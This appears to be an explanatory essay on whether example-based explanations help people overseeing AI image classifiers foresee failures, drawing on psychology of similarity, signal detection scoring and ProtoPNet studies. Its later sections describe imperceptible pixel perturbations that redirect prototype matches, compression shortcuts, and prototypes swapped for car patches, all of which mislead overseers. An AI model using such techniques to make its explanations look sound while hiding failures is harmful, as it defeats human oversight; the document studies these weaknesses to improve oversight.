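# Do exemplar-based explanations help overseers anticipate where an AI system will fail?

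## What exemplar-based explanations are and how failure prediction is measured

An exemplar-based explanation justifies an AI system's decision by showing stored cases that the system treats as similar to the current one. For example, a program that identifies bird species might label a photograph "Caspian tern" and show five stored photographs of Caspian terns. A person checking the label compares the pictures, sees that the birds look alike, and accepts it. In the example used in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the bird was actually an elegant tern. The program had given Caspian tern 64% and elegant tern 31%, according to the team's conference slides, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*.

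Designers show such examples partly in the hope of preventing this. Microsoft's design guidance recommends them for systems that handle images, audio or video, on the grounds that users who understand a system's reasoning can predict its behaviour. It also warns that the system's criteria for similarity may not make sense to users. Overseers need such predictions most, because they must decide when to rely on an AI system and when to distrust it. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight in high-risk settings, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that it depends on reliably detecting errors. Foreseeing errors would help overseers even more, but experiments are needed to determine whether examples make that possible.

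### The terms, by way of the tern

The bird program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It learned the classes from training data that included 5,994 labelled photographs from CUB-200, a standard collection covering 200 bird species. For each new photograph, it divides its confidence among the 200 species and reports the one with the largest share.

To reach that answer, the network turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that records what it has extracted from the picture (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common image network). Photographs with similar numbers are close together in the embedding, but this learned similarity may not match how alike the birds look to a person. A new photograph's nearest neighbour is the stored photograph whose embedding is closest to its own. Nguyen and colleagues measured the straight-line distance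 between embeddings.

The five tern photographs were all chosen from images labeled Caspian tern, because the model had predicted that class. They would have had that label whatever the bird was, so their agreement is no evidence that the prediction is right. The overseer can judge the prediction only by how closely the bird resembles those in the photographs.

A prototype is a case, or part of a case, that someone has chosen or a model has learned to represent a class. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that most methods select prototypes without using the model. An overseer who studies such prototypes learns about the data, but not about what the model does with it. The survey also covers counterfactuals (the closest cases to which the model gives a different label) and influential instances (the training cases that most affected the model). *Comparables XAI*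 (2026) lists prototypes, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals as the typical methods.

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent. Strictly, the term compares whole datasets, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and use. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In a semantic shift, as that paper uses the term, the labels change. A bird from outside the 200 species would be an example. The classifier would still name one of its 200 species, none of which would be correct, and the search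 would still return five photographs, because some stored pictures are always the nearest.

The elegant tern is one of the 200 species, so it was not such an input. The classifier confused two similar-looking species that were both in its training data. Learning to catch that kind of mistake does not by itself teach an overseer to predict what the classifier will do with an unfamiliar bird.

### Examples that decide and examples fetched afterwards

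The examples are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure retrieves them after the model has reached its decision without them. Deleting the Caspian tern photographs from the files would therefore not change the bird classifier's label.

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the same deletion could change the label, because the model keeps its training cases, finds the few closest to the new input and predicts from their labels. The neighbours shown as the explanation are therefore the ones that determined the prediction. Part-prototype networks also build the comparison into the decision. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It scores an input by how closely its parts match learned prototype parts, and its explanations, they write, are "actually used during classification". This guarantees that the network made the comparison,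 though a person might not see the likeness.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, studied post hoc systems they call twins, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a second module, running on the same data, retrieves precedents to explain it. In their example, a network estimates the price of a house, and the second module looks up similar houses that sold for about that much. The designer extracts the weight that the network gives to each feature (size, location, number of rooms) and uses those weights in the search, so that the two modules are consistent. Keane and Kenny class the result as justification, an account of why an answer is good, rather than transparency, an account of how the system reached it. They say that success requires extracted weights that are faithful to the network, a user with enough expertise to relate the retrieved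 cases to the new one, and a network that is reasonably accurate. The last condition is in tension with using the examples to find the network's failures.

With post hoc retrieval, unlike with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the designer can choose how to select examples without changing how the model makes decisions. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) compares two selection rules. One retrieves training cases that produce similar activations in the network. The other weights each activation by its connection to the predicted class before comparing cases, which favours neighbours that the network puts in that same class. The two rules can return different pictures for the same decision, so an overseer's impression of the model depends partly on a setting that doesn't affect the model's answers.

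Retrieved examples can still be informative. The same paper shows a handwritten 6 that a network misread as a 1, and explains the error with the neighbour retrieved for it, an image of a 1. Anyone can spot this error, but few people know terns well enough to spot a similar mistake with them. The apparent benefit of examples in an experiment may therefore depend largely on whether participants could have done the task without them.

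### Four tasks that go by similar names

Researchers have tested explanations by giving people quite different jobs, and a result on one of them does not carry over to the rest.

In output prediction, a person guesses the model's answer before seeing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) and specified that the guess must match the model's output "regardless of the true output". For the photograph of the elegant tern, the correct guess is "Caspian tern". The experimenter has to hide the model's answer, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, or participants could simply copy it. Exemplar-based explanations make this harder because five photographs labelled "Caspian tern" also reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided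 this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. They also tested counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to an altered input.

In error detection, the person sees the AI's answer and judges whether it is right. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to accept or reject the label given to a bird. A competent birdwatcher can reject "Caspian tern" without knowing how the classifier works. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants the explanations for four candidate predictions about one image and asked them to pick the correct prediction, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. They left out the class names to make people rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew. Both teams call their task "distinction", though the tasks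 differ. *Why not both?* (2023) measured error detection and simulation of the model separately, and noted that error detection closely resembled the participants' main prediction task.

In a joint decision task, the person sees the model's answer as advice and then gives a final answer, which the experimenter scores against the truth. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this use of AI advice as the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. The score depends on the person's skill, the model's accuracy and the person's willingness to defer to the model, so a change in any of them can improve it.

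Failure forecasting means predicting which kinds of input the model will get wrong, such as photos of terns taken against the light or photos of young birds. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested predictions about individual items. Participants saw an image and a question about it, but not the model's answer, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In a separate task, they predicted the model's exact answer. A forecast about a kind of input is a stronger claim because it has to hold for pictures that nobody has collected yet. To score one, an experimenter must gather inputs of that kind and check whether the model's error rate is higher on them.

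Only output prediction and failure forecasting are strictly anticipation, because in both the person makes a judgment before the model's answer is available. For example, someone deciding whether to install the bird classifier at a new reserve, where the light and species differ, has no answers to inspect. Error detection and joint decision happen after the model has answered.

Predicting a model's output is not quite the same as predicting its failure. A person may correctly predict that the model will answer "Caspian tern" without knowing that the answer is wrong, so the prediction warns of a failure only if the person can also identify the bird. When the model is right, anyone who knows the correct label can predict its answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal balanced their data between the model's right and wrong answers so that people could not succeed by guessing the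 true label.

### How to score an overseer

The obvious measure of failure prediction is accuracy, compared with a baseline. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, had people predict how a classifier would sort photographs into baseball and other subjects, in blocks of 20 of which it sorted 14 correctly. Someone who could recognise baseball and assumed the classifier was always right would score 70%, which is called the always-correct baseline. In the failure-prediction task of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, this baseline was 58.29%, so a score of 65% would beat the baseline there but not in the baseball study. The baseline also rises as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 95%.

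Two separate measures are more informative: the share of the model's errors that the overseer catches, and the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects. Errors that the overseer lets through are called false acceptances. An overseer can catch more errors by rejecting more answers indiscriminately, but will then reject more right answers too.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the mere readiness to reject. Langer and colleagues propose it for oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. The measure of discrimination is

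d′ = z(errors caught) − z(right answers rejected),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52 and 30% gives −0.52. The idea is that each answer strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious, and that wrong answers strike the overseer as more suspicious on average. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both groups scatter equally widely. Where the overseer draws the line for rejecting is a separate quantity, the response bias.

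In a hypothetical case, a classifier gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. An overseer first judges these answers without examples, and later judges a comparable set with examples.

| | Errors caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 14 (70%) | 40 (50%) | 54% | 0.52 |
| With examples | 10 (50%) | 24 (30%) | 66% | 0.52 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined |

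The examples raise accuracy by 12 points without making the overseer any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They make the overseer more trusting, which raises accuracy because most answers are right, but also lets four more errors through. Accepting every answer would have scored higher still. If the test had contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same two patterns of judgement would both have scored 60%, showing no gain. This is a good reason to balance a test, although a balanced test doesn't resemble a workplace in which errors are rare.

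The same calculation works for anticipation, with "predicted to fail" in place of "rejected". Berger and colleagues instead count a hit when a person follows correct advice and a false alarm when a person follows incorrect advice. This gives the same d′ because z(1 − p) = −z(p). However, they compute their rates only over cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, so their figures are not comparable with those from a study that counts every case.

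Small samples can make d′ misleading. If an overseer catches every error or none, z is infinite, so researchers commonly replace a share of 0 with 0.5/n and a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) does. If this correction is applied to the bottom row of the table, with n = 20 for the wrong answers and n = 80 for the right ones, the overseer who accepted everything gets a d′ of 0.54, slightly higher than the overseer who examined the answers.

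## What psychology and case-based reasoning predict

An overseer who compares a new bird with five photographs of Caspian terns has to judge how similar they are and then what the similarity implies. Some psychologists described this kind of judgment in equations long before anyone used examples to explain a neural network. The equations give a reason to hope that examples will help, because people already seem to classify many things by comparing them with remembered cases. Under the same equations, however, an overseer and an AI model can agree on every familiar case and still disagree about an unfamiliar one. The classic experiments used geometric forms, schematic faces and bars on a screen and didn't involve an AI system, so any predictions they support about oversight need separate tests.

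### Classification by remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new thing by retrieving stored examples that resemble it. A major view at the time was that people form a mental average of a category's members and compare new things with that average. This would explain why people who have studied a set of patterns classify the set's average almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns themselves, even though they have never seen it. Medin and Schaffer argued that remembered examples alone could produce this effect.

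In their theory, each dimension on which two things can differ, such as colour or shape, gets a number from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). Overall similarity is the product of these numbers, so one large difference can make it low however many other dimensions match. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody classifies it as one, because it isn't alive. In four experiments, this rule fitted people's classifications better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature.

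Multiplication also makes one close match count for more than two loose ones. Suppose each difference multiplies similarity by s. Two stored cases that each differ from the new one on two dimensions contribute a total of 2s². If one case differs on one dimension and the other on three, they contribute s + s³, which is larger by s(1 − s)². With s = 0.3, the totals are 0.18 and 0.33. This suggests that when an overseer looks at a row of retrieved photographs, one striking likeness may influence their judgment more than all the others combined.

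In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary by degree. In this version, the generalized context model, each case is a point in a psychological space, and the similarity of cases x and y is

s(x, y) = exp(−c Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|),

where |xᵢ − yᵢ| is the difference on feature i. The attention weight wᵢ sets how much that feature counts, and the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the model keeps Medin and Schaffer's multiplication. The probability that a person puts the new thing in category A rather than B is its summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored:

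P(A) = Σs_A / (Σs_A + Σs_B).

Nosofsky's working assumption was that the weights change with practice, as people shift their attention to the features that best separate the categories they are learning. They may then remember little about the other features. In Medin and Schaffer's example, a person who suspects that red cards belong in one category and green cards in another stores almost nothing about the shapes on the cards. An overseer can likewise study examples closely and not remember the feature the model relies on. One method for teaching people when to rely on a model treats them as nearest-neighbour reasoners.

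The exponential comes from Roger Shepard, whose 1987 law of generalisation describes how readily a response to one thing carries over to another. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, derive the law from a learner's uncertainty. A bird that has eaten one good worm can assume that the worm belongs to some region of edible things, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. The less another worm resembles the first, the fewer of the possible regions contain both.

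On a single dimension, if a region of length r is equally likely to lie in any position that contains the first worm, it also contains a worm at distance d from the first with probability 1 − d/r, or zero if d is greater than r. Averaging over all possible lengths gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off. If the learner's expectations about length follow the density μ²r exp(−μr), the average is exactly exp(−μd).

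The law also seems to hold for photographs, which overseers of image classifiers have to compare. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested it on three sets of natural images, using judgments from 2,406 people in the United States.

Shepard and Kannappan add that the curve moves towards the true pattern as the learner finds out which other things do and do not have the same consequence. Learners therefore benefit from negative cases as well as positive ones. The bird classifier's five photographs of Caspian terns include no negative cases.

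### A cow on sand

Nosofsky's formula can show what happens when a person and a model use the same examples but weight the features differently. Suppose both have stored only two cases, a cow on grass and a camel on sand. Any two cases differ by 0 or 1 in shape and by 0 or 1 in background, and c = 4. The person gives shape a weight of 0.9 and background 0.1. The model gives shape 0.2 and background 0.8, perhaps because the background made the two animals easy to tell apart in its training photographs.

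The first test case for both the person and the model is another cow on grass. It is identical to the stored cow, so its similarity to that cow is 1. It differs from the stored camel in both shape and background, so its distance from the camel is 1 whatever the weights, and its similarity to the camel is exp(−4) = 0.018. The person and the model therefore both answer "cow" with probability 1/1.018 = 0.98.

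Then they see a cow on sand, which differs from the stored cow only in background and from the stored camel only in shape. For the person, its similarity to the stored cow is exp(−4 × 0.1) = 0.67 and its similarity to the stored camel is exp(−4 × 0.9) = 0.03. For the model, the values are exp(−4 × 0.8) = 0.04 for the cow and exp(−4 × 0.2) = 0.45 for the camel.

| New animal | Judge | Similarity to stored cow | Similarity to stored camel | P("cow") |
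|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Person | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Cow on grass | Model | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Cow on sand | Person | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Cow on sand | Model | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The same two examples support opposite forecasts. If an overseer expects the model to use the examples as a person would, they will be almost sure that it can recognise a cow on sand, but the model will nearly always answer "camel".

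Nothing in the familiar cases could have warned the overseer. For a cow on grass, the probability of "cow" is 1/(1 + exp(−c)), and the weights do not appear in it. They matter only when shape and background come apart. For a cow on sand the probability is

P("cow") = 1/(1 + exp(−c(w_shape − w_background))),

which falls below one half as soon as background outweighs shape. Storing another thousand cows on grass and another thousand camels on sand would multiply both sums by the same factor and leave every probability where it was. An overseer could watch the model label such pictures for a year, agree with it every time, and learn nothing about what it would do in a desert.

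An example can still expose the difference if it is shown with the right input. The model's nearest neighbour for the cow on sand is the camel on sand, and a person who sees those two pictures together has a good chance of noticing the sand. But someone has to think of testing a cow on sand to get that warning before the model is in use. Real photographs also differ in many more than two ways. An odd neighbour might match the new picture in background, lighting, pose or camera angle, and the overseer would have to work out which of these the model had relied on.

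The example isolates one way forecasts can fail, though real image networks don't use this exact two-weight formula. This failure requires only that two features occurred together in the stored cases and that the person and the model weight them differently.

### Outside the range of the examples

The cow on sand combines familiar features in a new way. Other inputs, such as a darker photograph or a larger tumour, are unfamiliar because they are more extreme than anything in the training data. If people relied only on the closest case they remembered, they would give such inputs the same answer as that case.

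DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested how people extrapolate from examples. They told 108 Purdue University students that the length of one bar stood for the dose of an unknown substance, and asked them to set a second bar to the level of arousal the dose would cause. A third bar then showed the correct level. Over 200 trials, the students saw only doses between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answers followed a straight line for a third of the students, an exponential curve for another third, and an upside-down parabola for the rest. The students then judged 45 new doses without feedback, 15 inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

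Inside the range they had practised, the students missed by an average of 3.2 units on a scale of 250, hardly worse than the 2.4 they had reached by the end of training. Outside it, most students gave answers far beyond any they had practised, and in the right general direction. They consistently guessed too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

The parabola, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, shows how large these errors were. Students practised only on answers between 177 and 210, but the true values fall to about 2 at either end of the scale. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated in both directions. They averaged 63 for the lowest doses and 81 for the highest. A straight line continuing the curve from the edge of the trained range would reach 77 at either end of the scale.

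The model of learning that fitted best works in much the same way. It stores individual cases, finds the one nearest to the new dose and adjusts the remembered answer by the local slope:

answer = yᵢ + (x − xᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

Here x is the new dose, xᵢ is the nearest remembered dose, yᵢ is its answer, and the other terms come from the remembered doses on either side. At the edge of the range, the last case replaces the missing neighbour. A purely associative model, adapted from an exemplar model of categorisation, barely predicted answers beyond the range of trained answers. Two models that learned a general rule extrapolated but didn't reproduce the students' errors.

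Two students in the parabola group did not extrapolate and kept giving answers from training. Their results on familiar doses, or on new doses inside the training range, would not have shown this. Overseers of AI systems have the same problem, because two models that behave identically on ordinary inputs may behave quite differently on extreme ones. The experiment concerned a single measured quantity, but it suggests that a person who has studied a model's examples will tend to extend the trend beyond them, which a nearest-neighbour classifier can't do because it only repeats stored labels.

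Erickson and Kruschke (1996), in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, found another case in which participants did not classify by similarity alone. The stimuli varied on two dimensions, and participants could classify most of them by a simple rule about one dimension. Two stimuli were exceptions that participants had to memorise, each with its own label. The test included stimuli with more extreme values than any in training. Participants classified these by the rule even when the most similar training stimulus was an exception.

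ALCOVE, a leading exemplar model, could not account for this, but a hybrid model with separate components for rules and remembered cases could. Memory for cases was still necessary, because participants in a second experiment generalised more robustly when they had seen instances of the rule more often, which rules alone can't explain. *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reports a similar pattern in a new experiment, although by then a modified exemplar model had come closer to explaining the earlier results.

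These participants were learning categories, not judging how reliable an AI system was. If the finding carries over to overseers, a few examples of failure may not be enough to make them cautious. Someone who has seen a classifier label hundreds of birds correctly and two incorrectly may treat the two mistakes as exceptions to the rule that the classifier is right, then apply that rule even to a new bird that most resembles the two it mislabeled.

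### Similar in what respect?

So far "similar" has had a definite meaning because the formula's features and weights were already chosen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that without such a choice, calling two things similar means nothing, and that once we specify how they are similar ("they are the same colour"), the word "similar" adds nothing.

If every possible grouping of n things counts as a property that its members share, then any two of those things have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties in common. By this measure, a cow is as similar to a camel or a teapot as it is to another cow. To conclude that two cows are more alike, one has to decide that some groupings matter more than others.

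In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) defended the concept of similarity by arguing that people do settle the respects in which they compare things, and that the context and the act of comparison itself help to settle them. Earlier research had found that the weight of a feature is not fixed. Someone sorting animals for a zoo and someone sorting them for a children's book may disagree about whether a bat is like a mouse, even if each has a clear standard.

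This reply is convincing for one person doing one task, but it doesn't show that a person and a network judge similarity by the same standard. A birdwatcher's standard comes from trying to identify the species and from years of looking at bills and plumage. The network's standard comes from training that rewarded whatever helped to predict the labels, which could include the perch or the water behind the bird. Both standards are definite, but an overseer can't tell from a caption such as "most similar training images" which one was used to choose the pictures. The overseer will probably apply the birdwatcher's, especially when the photographs appear in a row under one species name, which encourages people to look for what that species has in common.

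### The nearest case and the most convincing case

Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. It rests on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. For solutions that are numbers, one way to write this is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y),

where f gives the correct solution, d is the distance between two problems and L limits how quickly solutions can change. Suppose that the price of a house changes by at most £2,000 for each square metre of floor and that nothing else matters. If the most comparable house is 5 square metres larger, its price is within £10,000 of the right answer.

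The assumption fails when the distance measure leaves out something important, as when two houses match in size, location and number of rooms but one has crumbling foundations. It also fails when the solution to the same problem changes over time, as with a comparable sale from before a fall in prices. If the nearest case is very far away, the inequality may still hold but allow too wide a range to be useful. In classification, there is always a boundary where a tiny change in the input produces a different label, such as the one between the elegant tern and the Caspian tern.

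An overseer who wants to foresee failures must also assume that the model tends to get inputs right or wrong together when they look alike to a person. The cow on sand violates this assumption, because the model gets it wrong even though it looks to a person very much like the cows that the model gets right.

Even when the assumption holds, the nearest case may not be the best one to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) cites Doyle and colleagues (2004) as showing that examples near a class boundary often offer more insight than those chosen only for closeness.

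A less similar case can justify a decision better than the most similar one. Suppose a system judges that a driver who has drunk five pints is over the legal limit. The nearest stored case is a person of the same weight who was over the limit after five and a half pints. Another person of that weight was over the limit after only four pints. This second case is less similar, but it supports the judgement better because it lies between the driver and the boundary. If four pints were too many, then five certainly are.

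The argument depends on knowing that more drink means more alcohol in the blood. Bird photographs have no comparable order, so a picture near the boundary between two tern species doesn't prove anything about a picture farther from it. The picture near the boundary can still show the overseer where the model's answer changes. A convincing case is also a problem for oversight because it will be just as persuasive when the system has made a mistake.

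Ford and Keane went in the opposite direction, replacing the nearest cases with typical members of the predicted class. They asked 98 people who didn't know Kannada, an Indian script, to judge whether a model had classified Kannada digits correctly. One group saw three neighbours chosen by the usual method, and the other saw three typical examples, which were farther from the digit being classified. On a five-point scale of correctness, the group with typical examples rated the model's wrong answers 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group. The two groups rated its right answers nearly the same, at 4.33 and 4.35.

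A plausible explanation is that the members of a wrong class nearest to the input resemble it, so they make the mistake look reasonable, while typical members make the mismatch easier to see. If so, boundary cases may be better for explaining a right answer and typical cases for exposing a wrong one. But the person who chooses the examples doesn't know in advance whether the model's answer is right.

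### How people interpret an explanation

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) used Shepard's law to model what people conclude from an AI system's explanation. They tested the theory with heat maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model), not with examples.

The theory starts from belief projection: without other information, people assume that the AI will answer as they would themselves. When an explanation arrives, they compare it with the explanation that they would have given for each possible answer. The closer the match, the more they believe that the AI gave that answer. In symbols, the belief that the AI put image x in class c after showing explanation e is

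P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp(−λ(1 − sim)),

where P(c | x) is the belief before the explanation, sim is the similarity between the explanation shown and the one the person would have given for c, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the two diverge. This has the same form as the choice rule for categories, with explanations in place of animals.

Suppose a person is 73% sure the AI will call a picture a toaster and 27% sure it will call it a quill. The heat map has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions the person would mark for a toaster and 0.6 to those they would mark for a quill. With λ = 5, seeing the heat map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the person's belief in "toaster" falls to 27%.

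Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, of which a ResNet-50 network had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw each image with two labels, the true one and a plausible alternative, and predicted which the network had chosen. Forty-one participants did this without explanations, and another 46 saw heat maps. Separate groups drew around the regions they thought important for each label, and these drawings represented the explanations people would have given.

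Without heat maps, participants predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the network had classified only about a third of the images correctly. Heat maps raised the rate of correct predictions by 14 percentage points on images the network had misclassified and lowered it by about 3 points on images it had classified correctly. The average gain over all 89 images was 8 points, but predictions became worse on 33 of them.

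The theory's predictions for individual images correlated with participants' answers at 0.86. Part of that fit comes from the starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues took from the group that saw the same images without explanations. But the full model predicted the answers better than the starting beliefs alone did. Its predictions became less accurate when they replaced its similarity measure with pixel-by-pixel differences, or when they replaced Shepard's falling curve with one that rises and then falls.

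The experiment that inspired this design showed people example images as well as heat maps, so a version with examples seems feasible. Researchers would need to ask people which pictures they would choose to justify each label, then measure how closely the model's pictures resembled them. If the theory applies, a picture of a camel on sand, shown as the nearest neighbour of a cow on sand, should shift an overseer's expectation sharply towards "camel", because nobody would choose that picture to justify "cow". Five photographs of Caspian terns should strengthen the expectation that the model will answer "Caspian tern", because a birdwatcher would choose similar pictures to justify that label.

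## Where a model's similarity differs from what people see

A birdwatcher who sees one tern's bill matched with another's will assume that the network compared bills. Part-prototype networks are a good place to test this assumption because the comparison is part of the decision and its formula is public. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on its prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The formula confirms the first two. It is much harder to establish whether a prototype represents the same thing in the network as it does to a person, and critics have concentrated on that question.

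### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Chen and colleagues resized each bird photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The front part of ProtoPNet, an ordinary image network, divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and gives each of the 49 positions a patch embedding, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. ProtoPNet also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species. Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a patch embedding.

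For every prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patch embeddings and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so one good match anywhere in the picture is enough. It multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight for each species, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities. The weight starts at 1 for the prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species, and a later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero.

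Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that embeddings have three numbers and that ε is 0.0001. A patch on the bill of the elegant tern has the embedding (0.6, 0.2, 0.9), and a Caspian tern prototype is (0.5, 0.2, 0.8). The squared distance is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the similarity is log(1.02/0.0201) = 3.93. If the network knew only two species and had two prototypes for each, the full calculation might look like this:

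| Prototype | d² to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Caspian tern, bill | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Caspian tern, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Elegant tern, bill | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Elegant tern, wing | 0.08 | 2.60 |

With weights of 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the other, the Caspian tern totals about 6.3 and the elegant tern about 5.6, which gives probabilities of 66% and 34%. The bill causes the error, since the wing slightly favours the elegant tern. An overseer can follow every step of this sum but cannot tell from it whether 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 represent the colour of the bill, its curve or the sky behind it.

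The logarithm also makes the score very sensitive to changes in distance when the distance is already small. Halving d² from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.68 to the similarity, as much as the gap between the two species, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds only 0.29. A shift in the embedding that reflects no visible difference could therefore change the label.

During most of training, the prototypes can take any values and need not correspond to a picture. To make them displayable, Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species, a step they call projection. They prove that confident, correct predictions stay correct if projection moves the prototypes only slightly. Projection guarantees that the displayed picture produced the stored numbers, but a person looking at the picture still has to guess which of its properties the numbers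 represent.

### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that, for ProtoPNet's explanations to make sense to people, the network should score two image patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They found cases where the network scored patches as similar but they looked different to people, and cases where the reverse was true.

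To find patches that the network scores as similar but people don't, the researchers started with correctly classified bird photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to the bird's head. Over 40 steps, they adjusted the pixels to raise the similarity score at a chosen wrong patch and lower it at the original one, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People couldn't see the difference. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received, and still classified the species correctly.

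The search covered 200 test photographs for each of two networks and counted as a success if it moved any of the five best-matching prototypes. It succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with the other. An overseer who had seen only the original explanations would have concluded that the network could locate a bird's head and expected the same explanation for any photograph that looked the same. Random noise is unlikely to produce such an exact pattern, so the result matters most where someone might tamper with the images. Training the networks to resist such tampering cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also cut their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

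The compression experiment produced failures without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two museums. Compression leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice, but the networks learned to use them. Three networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the original, uncompressed test photographs.

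The explanations gave no useful warning that the network's accuracy would fall by more than 30 points on clean photographs. For a compressed photograph, the network matched prototypes to image patches in ways that made sense to a person. When the researchers supplied the clean version of the same photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest. An overseer who had studied the explanations for compressed photographs would have thought that the network was comparing birds, and would probably have predicted that it would do at least as well on clean ones.

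This failure is like that of the cow on sand, except that the model relied on compression instead of the background. The designers fixed it by compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, which brought accuracy to between 74% and 78% on both kinds of test photograph. But they could do this only because they already knew compression was the problem.

### Birds explained by cars

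Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes rather than the input photographs. They used ProtoViT, a newer part-prototype network that compares embeddings by the angle between them instead of the distance. At the projection step, they used photographs of cars instead of birds, replacing each prototype with the car patch whose embedding was closest to it. The resulting network identified bird species with 85% accuracy, and its explanations matched parts of birds with parts of cars.

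This is possible because the final layer needs only a set of reference points that separate the species. A reference point can come from a wheel instead of a wing if the embeddings are close enough. Anyone who saw the whole cars would realise that something was wrong, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that the swap might be hard to notice when the display shows only small patches. An overseer is more likely to be misled by an untampered network, taking its bird prototypes as evidence that it recognises bills and wings as such, even though a network can reach 85% accuracy with prototypes that show neither.

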